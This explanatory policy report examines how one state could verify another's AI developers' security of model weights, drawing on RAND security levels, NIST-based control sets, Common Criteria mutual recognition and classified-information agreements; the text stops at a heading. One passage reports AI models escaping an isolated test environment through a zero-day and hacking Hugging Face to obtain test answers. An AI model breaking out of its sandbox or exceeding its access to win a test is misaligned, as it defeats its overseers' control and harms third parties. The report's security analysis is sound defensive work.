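# How one state can verify the security of another state's AI developers

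## What one state needs to know about another's AI developers

A government that wants to verify the security of another state's AI developers needs evidence that they can protect their most capable models from theft. No treaty or agency provides that evidence today. Governments check each other's work in related fields, such as certifying computer products and handling classified documents, and most ideas for verifying AI security borrow from those checks.

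A thief would take the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit a very large body of data. Developers store the weights as files, which run to terabytes for leading models. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without repeating the training.

Stealing a model's weights is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. A study of weight security by RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Besides the weights, a thief needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture,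 the structure into which the weights fit, though RAND's researchers think the weights might reveal the architecture. These prices and models are old, but theft remains attractive as long as the gap in costs is wide.

### Why a theft abroad matters at home

A developer can watch for misuse and close accounts when customers use a model through its service, but not when someone who has the weights runs the model on private machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many safeguards are in the weights or in layers closely tied to them. A thief who has the weights therefore has the safeguards too and can work on removing them. The agenda also warns that a state that steals weights could erase years of a competitor's technological lead and intensify the race between them.

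If a criminal group copies an AI model from a data centre in one country and uses it to attack hospitals in another, the second country suffers the consequences of security decisions it had no part in. The developer cannot take the copy back. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government must treat the security of American AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business judgement. Other governments have much the same stake in those companies' security but far less influence over it.

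The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, states that there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). RAND's researchers counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both appear to have leaked through outsiders who had received a copy legitimately. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

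AI models carried out the best-known break-in at an AI company since then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. The models were trying to get the answers to a test of hacking skill. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that they exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Neither article mentions a theft of model weights.

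The public record after December 2025 contains at least one serious intrusion, which was not a weight theft. This offers little reassurance, because national security specialists told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intrusions by skilled groups often last for years before anyone notices. A developer may not know that someone has stolen its weights, and a foreign government relying on the developer's announcements would know even less.

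### Who would check whom

The verifying state is the one that wants the evidence, and the host state is where the developer or its data centre is located. Three pairings of verifying and host states seem plausible, each with a different level of trust.

Verification is easiest to start between allies, since they already exchange secrets and may want to share models or place data centres on each other's soil. But the Trump administration has not published its framework for AI models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists whether it bars sharing models with foreign governments as one of the unknowns. An ally that cannot have a model might still want to know that nobody else can steal it. It is hard to predict whether Washington would show that ally how a company protects the model.

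A regulator may also want to check a foreign company that sells in its market. The regulator has leverage because it controls the company's access to customers there, but checking is difficult because the model weights, engineers and logs may all be outside its jurisdiction.

Verification is hardest between rivals. The United States and China each have reason to worry that a criminal group or a third state could steal from the other's developers. But each also has an intelligence service that the other's developers must keep out, and a detailed account of a company's defences would be useful to that service. Proposals for this case therefore focus on evidence that reveals little. *AI Security Priorities*, for example, suggests that hardware that keeps custody of the weights could support multilateral verification by giving states a basis for checkable promises about where models run and who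 has access.

In every pairing, the host state may itself try to steal the model weights. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret. Its researchers add that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets, and they include military takeover in their list of ways to steal weights. A verifying state therefore has to say whether it wants the weights protected against everyone or against everyone except the host government. The second is a smaller request, and probably the only one a rival would agree to.

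### Three claims of rising strength

If the host state agrees to a check and the visitors are satisfied, they could have learned any of three things, and the usefulness of the check depends on which one.

The weakest claim, the control claim, is that a control exists and works on the day of the check. A control is a single protective measure, such as two-person approval for copying weights. A competent inspector with a few days and some cooperation can usually settle this claim.

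The coverage claim is stronger because it requires the control to apply to every copy of the weights, all the time. Leading developers keep more than one copy. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, use inside the company, service to the public over the internet, and installation on the premises of another organisation that runs the model independently. Each may involve further copies, and backups add more. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route, and its researchers warn that a thief can succeed through such a copy even if the security of everything else is comprehensive. To establish coverage, an inspector needs a complete inventory and some evidence about the days between visits, but an undeclared copy would be missing from both.

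The verifying state wants to confirm the resistance claim, that an attacker of a stated class would fail to take the weights. A list of controls can't establish this, because attackers look for whatever the controls missed. The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the problem. OpenAI had placed its models in what the company called a highly isolated environment, where the only permitted network access was to install software packages through an internal proxy. An inspector could have confirmed that this restriction was in place even on the day the models got around it. The models found a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in the package registry software and worked their way from there to the open internet.

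Resistance also depends on how often the attacker tries. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a one per cent chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give the attacker about a 63 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders or teach the attackers something. Still, a claim that some class of attacker "would fail" means little until the parties agree on a period and a number of attempts.

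### The five security levels

To make the resistance claim, two governments need a shared way of describing attackers. The most widely used one for AI comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists from national security agencies, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 attack vectors, meaning routes by which someone could get at the weights. These range from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. Some are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model to imitate the original's outputs without accessing the weights file.

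RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skills, and defined a security level for each class. The experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters, then adjusted these assignments through further rounds of consultation.

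| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying, two independent security layers |
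| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network outside production use, eight independent layers |

The definition of SL5 is more tentative than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most or all of the attacks in question, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

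Meeting a level on the scale doesn't show that a company can withstand attackers stronger than those the level covers. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably beyond the three lower classes of attacker and feasible for at least one of the two higher classes, so a company can fully meet SL3 and still be vulnerable to all eight. A government worried about a rival's intelligence service would learn rather little from a finding that a company meets SL3.

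The other is that the experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed over details at SL3, but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two governments could therefore agree, after a flawless inspection, that every SL5 measure was in place and still disagree about whether the weights were safe.

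A security level can also become outdated. RAND's feasibility scores describe the attackers of 2024, and its researchers warned that some scores could change substantially. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told Reuters after the Hugging Face break-in that leading AI models were closing the gap with the best human attackers. If he is right, people whom RAND would have placed in a low class can now use AI models to gain some of the skills of a higher one. The definition of SL3 would stay the same, but the attackers it has to stop would be more dangerous.

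### From a scale to a checklist

An inspector could not apply the levels as first published. RAND meant its lists of measures to inform a security team's judgement, and described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An assessor would have to decide, for example, what counts as an "insider threat program".

That changed for two of the five levels in 2026. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that its researchers judged highly feasible. The researchers adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that federal agencies use to secure their own systems. They expect that a company could put the controls in place step by step within six to twelve months.

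At the top of the scale, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same NIST catalogue. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The attacker it considers is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is an overlay that repeats NIST controls word for word, fills in some of the blanks that NIST leaves to the user, and adds guidance for AI. The online edition, updated in June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain risk.

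The SL5 draft lists only 43 controls, fewer than SL3, because it covers only those with long lead times, such as constructing shielded buildings and buying suitable chips. A company has to start on these years ahead if it wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft leaves most of the ordinary controls to later versions, so nobody can yet use it to certify a company at SL5. NIST has meanwhile started on its own overlays. It published a concept paper on securing AI systems in August 2025 and has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

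### One control, checked

Two-person approval shows how such a checklist works. The NIST catalogue lists it under access control as AC-3(2), which requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for commands or actions that the organisation itself defines. Thiergart and colleagues add that the organisation's list should concentrate on operations that involve the protected models or the cryptographic keys to them. For an operation on weights, they require at least one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted of five tiers of staff. They also want technology to enforce the rule, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

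NIST's companion guide for assessors, Special Publication 800-53A, sets out three methods: examine, interview and test. An assessor would begin with the documents, including the access policy, the list of commands that need two approvals, the system's design and current settings, and the records of past approvals. The list deserves the closest reading because a company might require two approvals to download the weights but forget that a backup tool can copy the same files with only one approval. Each company writes its own list, so two companies can both pass this control while protecting different things. A verifying state would therefore have to agree the contents of the list before the visit.

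The assessor then interviews the people who give approvals about what they check before they agree, and asks engineers what happens when the second approver is unavailable at night. Most organisations have some emergency procedure, and it may need only one person. Staff may also describe undocumented habits, such as approving a trusted colleague's requests without reading them.

The assessor then tests the mechanism. With the company's permission, an employee tries to copy a harmless file that has the same protection as the weights, using only one approval. The system should refuse. For a harder test, the assessor can have one person approve the copy from two accounts, use a former employee's account, or have a single administrator try to switch the rule off and make the copy. After each attempt, the assessor checks the log for a matching entry.

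If all this goes well, it supports the control claim for the system under test. If nobody could have altered the logs, they extend the finding to the past, but only for copying that went through that system. They do not record a copy that the company made before it introduced the rule, or one on a partner's servers. The coverage claim would need the same work at every location that holds weights, and some reason to believe the list of locations.

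Two-person approval gives the resistance claim only slight support. It makes bribery more expensive because the attacker now needs two employees, but the pair may collude, so NIST advises in its commentary that the duty be rotated. A thief who breaks into the software that counts the approvals doesn't need an employee. For this reason, RAND's higher levels include several independent layers, and its researchers caution that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

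Someone also has to certify the result. Thiergart and colleagues give the power to accredit buildings that house SL5 systems to the company's chief security officer or site security manager. This is workable for a company that wants to govern itself, but a foreign government would be getting a certificate that the inspected party had issued to itself. It would need an assessor it had reason to trust and a stated assurance level, the grade auditors give to the confidence a finding deserves.

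### Know-how is harder to enclose

Weights are hard to steal quickly because the files are so large. If a company's hardware lets data leave the protected area at no more than one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to get out, which gives the defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are practical for a company that serves customers over the internet, but an inspector could physically examine the hardware that enforces them.

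Research know-how is valuable and hard to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models roughly every eight months, almost a threefold gain each year. A decisive idea may be short enough to explain in one conversation. It may be recorded in code, documents and chat messages, and researchers who know it may mention it at a conference or take it to a new employer.

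Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against insights, and participants in their study rated those that work through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. The study's main remedy is compartmentalization, where each person knows only a part and few know the whole. It defines five levels of insight security to match the five levels for weights. The top two could mean isolated offices, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily research more than securing weights does.

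A finding about the security of a developer's weights does not cover its know-how. A developer could guard its files perfectly while a departing employee took the method for making them. Whoever obtained the method would still need chips, data and time to train a model, so the loss would take effect more slowly than a theft of weights. It would also be much harder for a foreign inspector to investigate, since there is no inventory of what people know. For that reason, it makes sense for a verification agreement to begin with weights, as long as the parties do not assume it protects everything a developer has.

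### A common yardstick

The levels, the SL3 controls and the SL5 draft are all American, and two of the three build on an American government catalogue. China has its own Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 made mandatory. Operators place each information system in one of five grades. They register systems of grade two and above with the public security authorities, and an approved outside body must test those of grade three and above at least once a year. China therefore already has assessors and regular inspections, although the scheme covers information systems in general and was not designed around model weights.

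RAND and China both grade security on five-level scales, but the resemblance is partly a coincidence. RAND grades a system by which attackers it can keep out. In China, the operator starts by asking how much harm would follow if someone damaged the system, first to citizens and organisations, then to public order, and at the top to national security. China's grade three and RAND's SL3 therefore don't measure the same thing.

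The Chinese grades come closer to the SL scale in the scheme's technical standard, GB/T 22239-2019, which sets out the protection each grade should achieve. A grade-three system should withstand organised outside groups with fairly ample resources, and a grade-four system should withstand state-level hostile organisations. On paper, these grades look close to SL3 and SL4. The published standard omits the requirements for grade five, so it can't be used for a comparison with SL5.

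Chinese certificates and RAND's levels also assess different things. A Chinese certificate covers a system, while RAND's levels apply to the weights wherever they are. A developer could hold a grade-three certificate for its customer-facing service and keep the same weights on a research cluster with a lower grade or none. An American inspector offered that certificate would have to ask which systems hold copies of the weights, and a Chinese inspector should ask the same question of an American company with a certificate for its cloud service.

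Officials who wanted to bring the two schemes together could start with individual controls rather than grades. Engineers in both countries could use the same definitions and checks for two-person approval to copy weights, limits on how fast data can leave, and a register of copies. Agreement on these would give both sides a common form of the control claim. A common form of the resistance claim would take longer, because each government would have to say which attackers the other's developers should be able to stop, and those attackers would include its own intelligence service.

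## Mutual recognition of certificates: the Common Criteria arrangement

Governments already have a common form of the control claim for computer products. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), a manufacturer describes in a fixed format what its product protects, and a laboratory checks the description. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) recognize each other's certificates, so a firewall tested in Canada can be sold to the Japanese government without being tested again. The CCRA had 36 member countries in August 2025, after Cyprus joined, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025).

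The members certify products rather than companies such as AI developers, but a data centre that holds model weights contains many products of the kind they certify. The members have also spent more than 25 years working out when to rely on a foreign government's judgement about security.

### One chip's path to a certificate

In 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified a security chip from the German semiconductor company Infineon. Such chips store cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them.

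A manufacturer starts by writing a security target, which specifies the exact product under test, lists the threats to it and describes the functions that counter them. BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001* (2026) identifies Infineon's product by codes for the hardware and its releases, and lists a suite of cryptographic software as optional. The certificate covers only the product as specified.

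A manufacturer that writes its own security target could include only requirements that are easy to meet. Buyers therefore prefer targets that follow a protection profile, a template of threats and requirements for a whole class of products. Infineon's chip conforms to a profile for security chips in general, which covers threats such as physical probing of the circuits and the leakage of secrets through power use or electromagnetic emissions.

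The manufacturer then hires a licensed laboratory, in this case TÜV Informationstechnik, a private company in Essen. Its staff read the design documents, repeat some of Infineon's tests, run their own and try to break the chip. They send their findings to BSI, the government certification body, which supervises the work and decides whether to issue the certificate. BSI also publishes a report on what the laboratory examined.

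A purchasing official in another member state can now look up the chip and accept it without commissioning new tests. BSI certified the chip at EAL 6, the second-highest assurance level in the standard, but the CCRA mark on the certificate covers components only up to EAL 2, so that official gets less assurance than a German one does.

### Seven levels of assurance

An evaluation assurance level, or EAL, describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product. Each higher level requires more evidence from the manufacturer and more work by the laboratory.

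| Level | Name in the standard | Main addition | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL 1 | Functionally tested | Description of the interfaces, independent tests | Basic |
| EAL 2 | Structurally tested | Outline of the design, the manufacturer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller testing, security of the development site | Basic |
| EAL 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design, source code | Enhanced-basic |
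| EAL 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design in a structured notation | Moderate |
| EAL 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Formal model of the security rules | High |
| EAL 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical proof about the design | High |

The last column refers to attack potential, a score that evaluators calculate from the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product and access to it, and the equipment needed. RAND's security levels are also based on the attacker, but RAND includes bribery and planted employees among the attacks, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory scores attacks on the product.

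A product can have a high EAL but few security functions. A manufacturer could get a device with one trivial security function certified at EAL 5, and a buyer who looked only at the number would think it safer than an EAL 2 firewall with dozens of functions.

EAL 3 is the first level at which evaluators look at the manufacturer as well as the product. They check how the company protects its designs during development, with measures such as locks, staff vetting and controls on file access, and they normally visit the site. This part of the Common Criteria most resembles an inspection of an AI developer, and it starts one level above the highest that CCRA members generally accept from each other.

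### What the members accept

Under the original arrangement of May 2000, members recognised certificates up to EAL 4. The current text, ratified in September 2014, lowered the general limit to EAL 2, with a transition period until September 2017, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. If a certificate is for a higher level, the other members recognise it only up to the limit.

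The 2014 text keeps EAL 4 as the ceiling for products that follow a collaborative protection profile. An international technical community of manufacturers, laboratories and government agencies writes each profile and its tests. The shared tests are meant to make two laboratories more likely to reach the same verdict. Without a shared profile, a government would be relying on an unfamiliar laboratory's judgement about how thoroughly to test.

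Members may issue certificates or only accept them. Common Criteria had 18 issuing schemes in March 2023, and the countries that joined in 2024 and 2025 (Belgium, Jordan, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus) all joined as accepting members. New Zealand left certification to Australia in 2021, and Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it stopped because product evaluation was becoming less relevant to overall security and few British developers or buyers wanted it. It still accepts foreign certificates as "providing a level of confidence".

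A country that wants to issue certificates first has to let experienced members watch its certification body handle a real case, which is called shadow certification. Afterwards, members reassess each other's bodies, ideally at least every five years. The assessors look at how the body works and don't retest the products it has passed. For AI, the equivalent would be a German team that watches American inspectors examine a developer and then trusts their later findings.

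Under Article 3 of the arrangement, a member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national or international law. It may also refuse one for any application that protects classified information. This second exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a government that classified the weights of its most capable models would no longer have to accept foreign certificates for the equipment that protects them.

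Only government bodies participate in the CCRA and its European counterpart. The European agreement, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), excludes purely commercial certification bodies because recognition requires mutual trust between governmental organisations as well as compliance with standards. A private firm can run the laboratory, as TÜV does, but a state has to vouch for the result. Under this model, an AI developer that hired a reputable auditor would still need a state to vouch for the audit.

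### Europe's smaller circle

The Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security, or SOG-IS, limits membership to governments in the European Union and the European Free Trade Association. The 2010 text lists eight national agencies as participants, including those of France, Germany and Britain, which was then an EU member. They recognise certificates up to EAL 4 without requiring a collaborative profile, and they recognise higher levels in agreed technical domains, including smart cards and similar chips.

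The higher levels have stricter conditions. A certification body must prove extra competence for each domain, and the group works out common attack methods that laboratories in that domain must use. All existing participants must agree before a new body can join. Recognition then starts on a fixed date for each country. Germany began accepting protection profiles from Italy in December 2010, but from Sweden and Norway only in May 2013, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*.

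SOG-IS participants commit to recognising each other's certificates, but if talks over a disputed certificate fail, a participant can refuse it and notify the others. The EU has since turned recognition among its members into law, so a certificate issued in one member state under its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, is valid in all of them. The EUCC has applied since February 2025 and has two levels, "substantial" and "high". It departs from the SOG-IS rule on commercial bodies by letting accredited private bodies issue certificates at the "substantial" level. For "high", the level of Infineon's chip, a national authority must issue the certificate or authorise another body to do so.

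Outside the EU, the chip's EUCC certificate is recognised only as far as other agreements allow, which under the CCRA means up to EAL 2. The states that recognise each other's certificates at the highest levels have compared attack methods for years and share a court that can settle their disputes. Allies that wanted to recognise each other's findings about AI developers at a useful depth would probably also have to start with a small group.

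### China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia belongs to the CCRA. The Common Criteria Users Forum's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* names 28 signatories, and Common Criteria has announced eight more since late 2018. The 36 include the United States, India, Israel, Turkey and Pakistan, so members don't all have to be allies.

Both countries have adopted ISO/IEC 15408 as a national standard (GB/T 18336 in China), so a Chinese laboratory could test a gateway against the same requirements as a German one. A Chinese manufacturer can also have its product tested and certified in a member state of the arrangement. But the United States and European countries have not committed to accept the Chinese government's certificates, and China has not committed to accept theirs.

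Such a commitment would be hard to give. Shadow certification lets foreign officials sit in while evaluators discuss a product's weaknesses, and a government might prefer to keep a serious flaw in a rival's equipment secret so that its own intelligence service could exploit it. However, a rival can test a product in its own laboratory, which it can't do with a company. China could buy the same model of gateway that an American AI developer uses and test it without trusting an American certificate. It would still have to find out whether the developer's units matched the one it had bought.

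### EUCLEAK

Security chips get the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations, but even these can miss flaws. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, a paper on a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. By his count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

The flaw concerns digital signatures, with which a chip proves that it holds a secret key. To sign a message with the numerical fingerprint *h*, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k*, derives a public value *r* from it and computes

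*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *d* is the long-term secret key and *n* is a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and get the key, *d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*. The chip must therefore reveal nothing about *k* while it works.

Infineon's library took slightly different amounts of time to compute the inverse *k*⁻¹ depending on the numbers involved. Roche measured the differences with an electromagnetic probe next to the chip and used them to recover the key. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small Yubico device that people plug in to log in to their accounts. An attacker needs the device for a few minutes, equipment worth roughly €11,000 and considerable skill, and ends up with a working copy of the login key. Roche's calculations afterwards took about a day, which he thought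 more engineering could reduce to under an hour. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group reproduced the attack.

This was a failure by the system's own standards. The profile for security chips lists leakage through emissions as a threat, and products evaluated against the strongest attackers should withstand a skilled person with a probe. If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had just a five per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or under two per cent. Either the evaluators had almost no chance of seeing the flaw or, more plausibly, the evaluations were far from independent. They concerned one company's library, and SOG-IS encourages the reuse of earlier results to save money. A laboratory that accepts a component because another laboratory has already examined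 it repeats any mistake the first one made.

Mutual recognition carries the same risk across borders. When 36 governments accept one certificate, they all rely on a single examination of the product. A verifying state that relied on another country's inspection of an AI developer would also depend on a single examination, and might do better to pay for a second inspection of the few most important controls.

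Infineon had already written a corrected library when Roche published, but as far as he knew it had not yet passed an evaluation. A buyer who insisted on a certificate would therefore have got the flawed version for a while. BSI later issued new certificates for three Infineon trusted platform modules, chips that store keys inside computers, with updated software. It was still analysing other products when it answered questions for heise online's *EUCLEAK*. A spokesperson said that manufacturers inform their own customers, and that BSI had also notified its partners through the SOG-IS disclosure process.

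Yubico had switched to its own library in May 2024 and considered the risk from older keys low. It can't update a key's firmware after production, as heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* explains, so keys already in use stay vulnerable. Another manufacturer, Swissbit, found the flaw in its own keys.

BSI investigated German passports and identity cards, some of which contain Infineon chips, and concluded that the attack doesn't work on them because they don't combine the chips with Infineon's library, according to heise online. Certification helped with the repair. Because certificates are public and identify exact versions, Roche could draw up a table of products likely to contain the library. In 2026, BSI recertified one of the chip lines in that table (BSI, *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004*, 2026). An AI developer's internal tools have no public record of this kind, so an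 outsider who discovered a flaw in one would struggle to find out who else was using it.

### Which parts of an AI developer are products

Several products that help protect the weights from theft could get a certificate today. Technical communities have published collaborative profiles for encrypted drives, network devices and firewalls, and dedicated security components, which include key-storage modules. A developer could encrypt the weights on certified drives, keep the keys in a certified module and send all traffic through a certified gateway. Every CCRA member would recognise those certificates.

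But the certificates would leave out much of what a verifying state cares about. The profile for network devices assumes that administrators are trustworthy and that someone else protects the building. Those assumptions are reasonable for an office router, but they exclude the threat of a disgruntled insider, and a developer has to protect its model weights against that threat to reach SL3. The drive-encryption profile mainly protects against the loss or theft of a drive that is switched off, while a developer's servers run continuously with the weights unlocked.

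The assurance is also weak relative to the threat. A collaborative profile can go up to EAL 4, but the one for network devices requires only the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis, against attackers with basic potential. RAND's scale doesn't map neatly onto the Common Criteria, but the intelligence agencies at SL4 are clearly far above "basic". A verifying state worried about them would want products evaluated as Infineon's chip was, and the CCRA would give it no assurance that other members had accepted anything above EAL 2.

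A more basic difference is that a verifying state doesn't own the developer's equipment. A government that buys a certified firewall installs it and can see that it is running. A verifying state would have to establish that the developer had installed the certified version, left it in the tested configuration and put every copy of the weights behind it. A certificate helps with the control claim, because an inspector who finds a certified gateway needn't take it apart, but it doesn't help with the coverage claim.

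### Why a company is not a fixed product

The method depends on a target that does not change, so it is poorly suited to certifying a whole developer, though that would be simpler. When a manufacturer changes a certified product, the certification body decides whether the change is small enough for a maintenance procedure or requires a new evaluation. Even though chip designs change slowly, Infineon's recertified chip line was on the seventh version of its certificate in 2026.

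An AI developer changes its systems often. In a single week, engineers may update the software that runs on the training cluster, rent servers from a new cloud provider and give a research team access to a new model. An evaluation takes months, so the systems would have changed by the time the laboratory finished its report. CCRA certificates stay on the main list for five years, which would be meaningless for systems like these.

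Cloud services have a milder version of the problem, because the operator can change the software under a certified product without the customer noticing. A technical community working on this published a second version of its guidance for cloud evaluations in March 2025. Company-wide certificates such as ISO 27001 avoid the problem by assessing how a company manages security, but they provide less information about any particular system.

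It makes sense to draw the boundary around something small that the developer could agree not to change often. A storage system for weights is a good candidate, because researchers need to alter models and training code every day but have little reason to alter the machine that stores the finished files and controls access to them.

### A protection profile for weight storage

No collaborative profile exists for such a system. Anyone writing one would first have to define the system's boundary, which should include the servers that store the weights and any backups, the module that holds the keys, the software that approves requests, and every network connection out of the enclosure.

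They would then have to list the threats, and they couldn't borrow much of that list from existing profiles. It should include an administrator who tries to copy the weights, a stolen employee account, a malicious software update and a slow leak through a permitted connection. The profile could still assume guards at the door, but it would have to drop the assumption that administrators are honest, which would rule out many ordinary storage products.

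The requirements have to be specific enough for two laboratories to test them in the same way. The profile would need to list the operations that require two-person approval, so that a developer can't shorten the list. It would also need to set a number for the limit on outgoing data, because the one-terabyte file that takes three months to leave at one megabit per second would take a little over two hours at one gigabit. The system should also record every copy it releases in a log that no single administrator can alter. A verifying state could compare that log with the developer's inventory of copies to begin checking the coverage claim.

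Such a system must release the weights to the machines that run the model. The profile would have to state which machines qualify and how they prove it, or a thief could pass off another machine as one of them. The profile would also need to set a grade of vulnerability analysis. A grade aimed at highly capable attackers would suit the threat, but it would exceed what the CCRA recognises, even for a collaborative profile. Either the members would have to amend the arrangement, or a smaller group would have to go ahead on its own, as the Europeans did with chips.

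The profile for dedicated security components gives an idea of how long the work might take. Its technical community published a first paper on capabilities, assumptions and threats for public comment in December 2016. A draft of the profile followed well over two years later, in May 2019, and the finished version 16 months after that, in September 2020. For weight storage, getting from the threats to a draft could easily take longer, because the participating governments would be discussing attacks that some of their own agencies carry out.

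## Inspection visits between allies: security agreements for classified information

Allies that share military secrets already inspect how well they protect each other's secrets, including at private companies. Unlike a Common Criteria certificate, the inspections cover how an organisation vets its staff, guards its buildings and keeps track of its documents, which is closer to what a verifying state would want to know about an AI developer.

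The legal basis for inspection visits is usually a general security agreement, in which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information. The United States has such agreements with about 72 countries, according to *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook chapter for American officials from Defense Security Cooperation University. Governments accept the inspections because they get something in return. When the Philippines signed an agreement with Washington in November 2024, its defence department expected access to "higher capabilities and big-ticket items", GMA News reported.

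### The agreement between the United States and Japan

The full text of the 2007 agreement between the United States and Japan is public, in Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *秘密軍事情報の保護のための秘密保持の措置に関する日本国政府とアメリカ合衆国政府との間の協定*. Before giving a Japanese manufacturer a secret missile design from the United States, for example, the Japanese government must make sure that the company can protect it and that everyone who needs access has a security clearance. Japanese officials must then inspect each site where the company stores or uses the design, once at the start and periodically afterwards. The company keeps a register of the people with access. The same rules apply to subcontractors.

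Japan must protect the design in a way "substantially equivalent" to how the United States would, as far as Japanese law allows. Under the agreement's table of equivalent markings, an American "Secret" document becomes *gokuhi* in Japan. If Japan loses the design, or thinks it may have, it must tell the United States immediately, investigate, and report what it found and what it will do to prevent it from happening again.

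American and Japanese officials may visit each other's countries to discuss security procedures and watch them in operation. The two governments must first consult and agree on the places and manner of each visit, so neither has the right to inspect unannounced or to choose the sites alone.

### Clearance by the host state

Each government names a national security authority to run the system and deal with its counterpart. In an agreement between Australia and France, published by the Parliament of Australia, the authorities are the Attorney-General's Department in Canberra and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security in Paris.

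The host state decides who may handle the partner's secrets. It grants a facility clearance to a company it considers able to protect classified information, and a personnel clearance to an individual after a background check. The partner accepts both clearances and can ask whether a particular company or person has one, and at what level, but the host state keeps its files on them. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles such requests about foreign companies, following the procedure in its *Security Assurances for Cleared Individuals and Facilities*.

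*DoDD 5230.11* (1992), a US Department of Defense directive on sharing military secrets, bars American officials from disclosing any to foreign nationals until the recipients' government has vouched for them. The officials don't interview the recipients themselves. Under this kind of mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's vetting of people and buildings, so if the host state fails to detect a spy, its partner will too.

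### What an American survey covers

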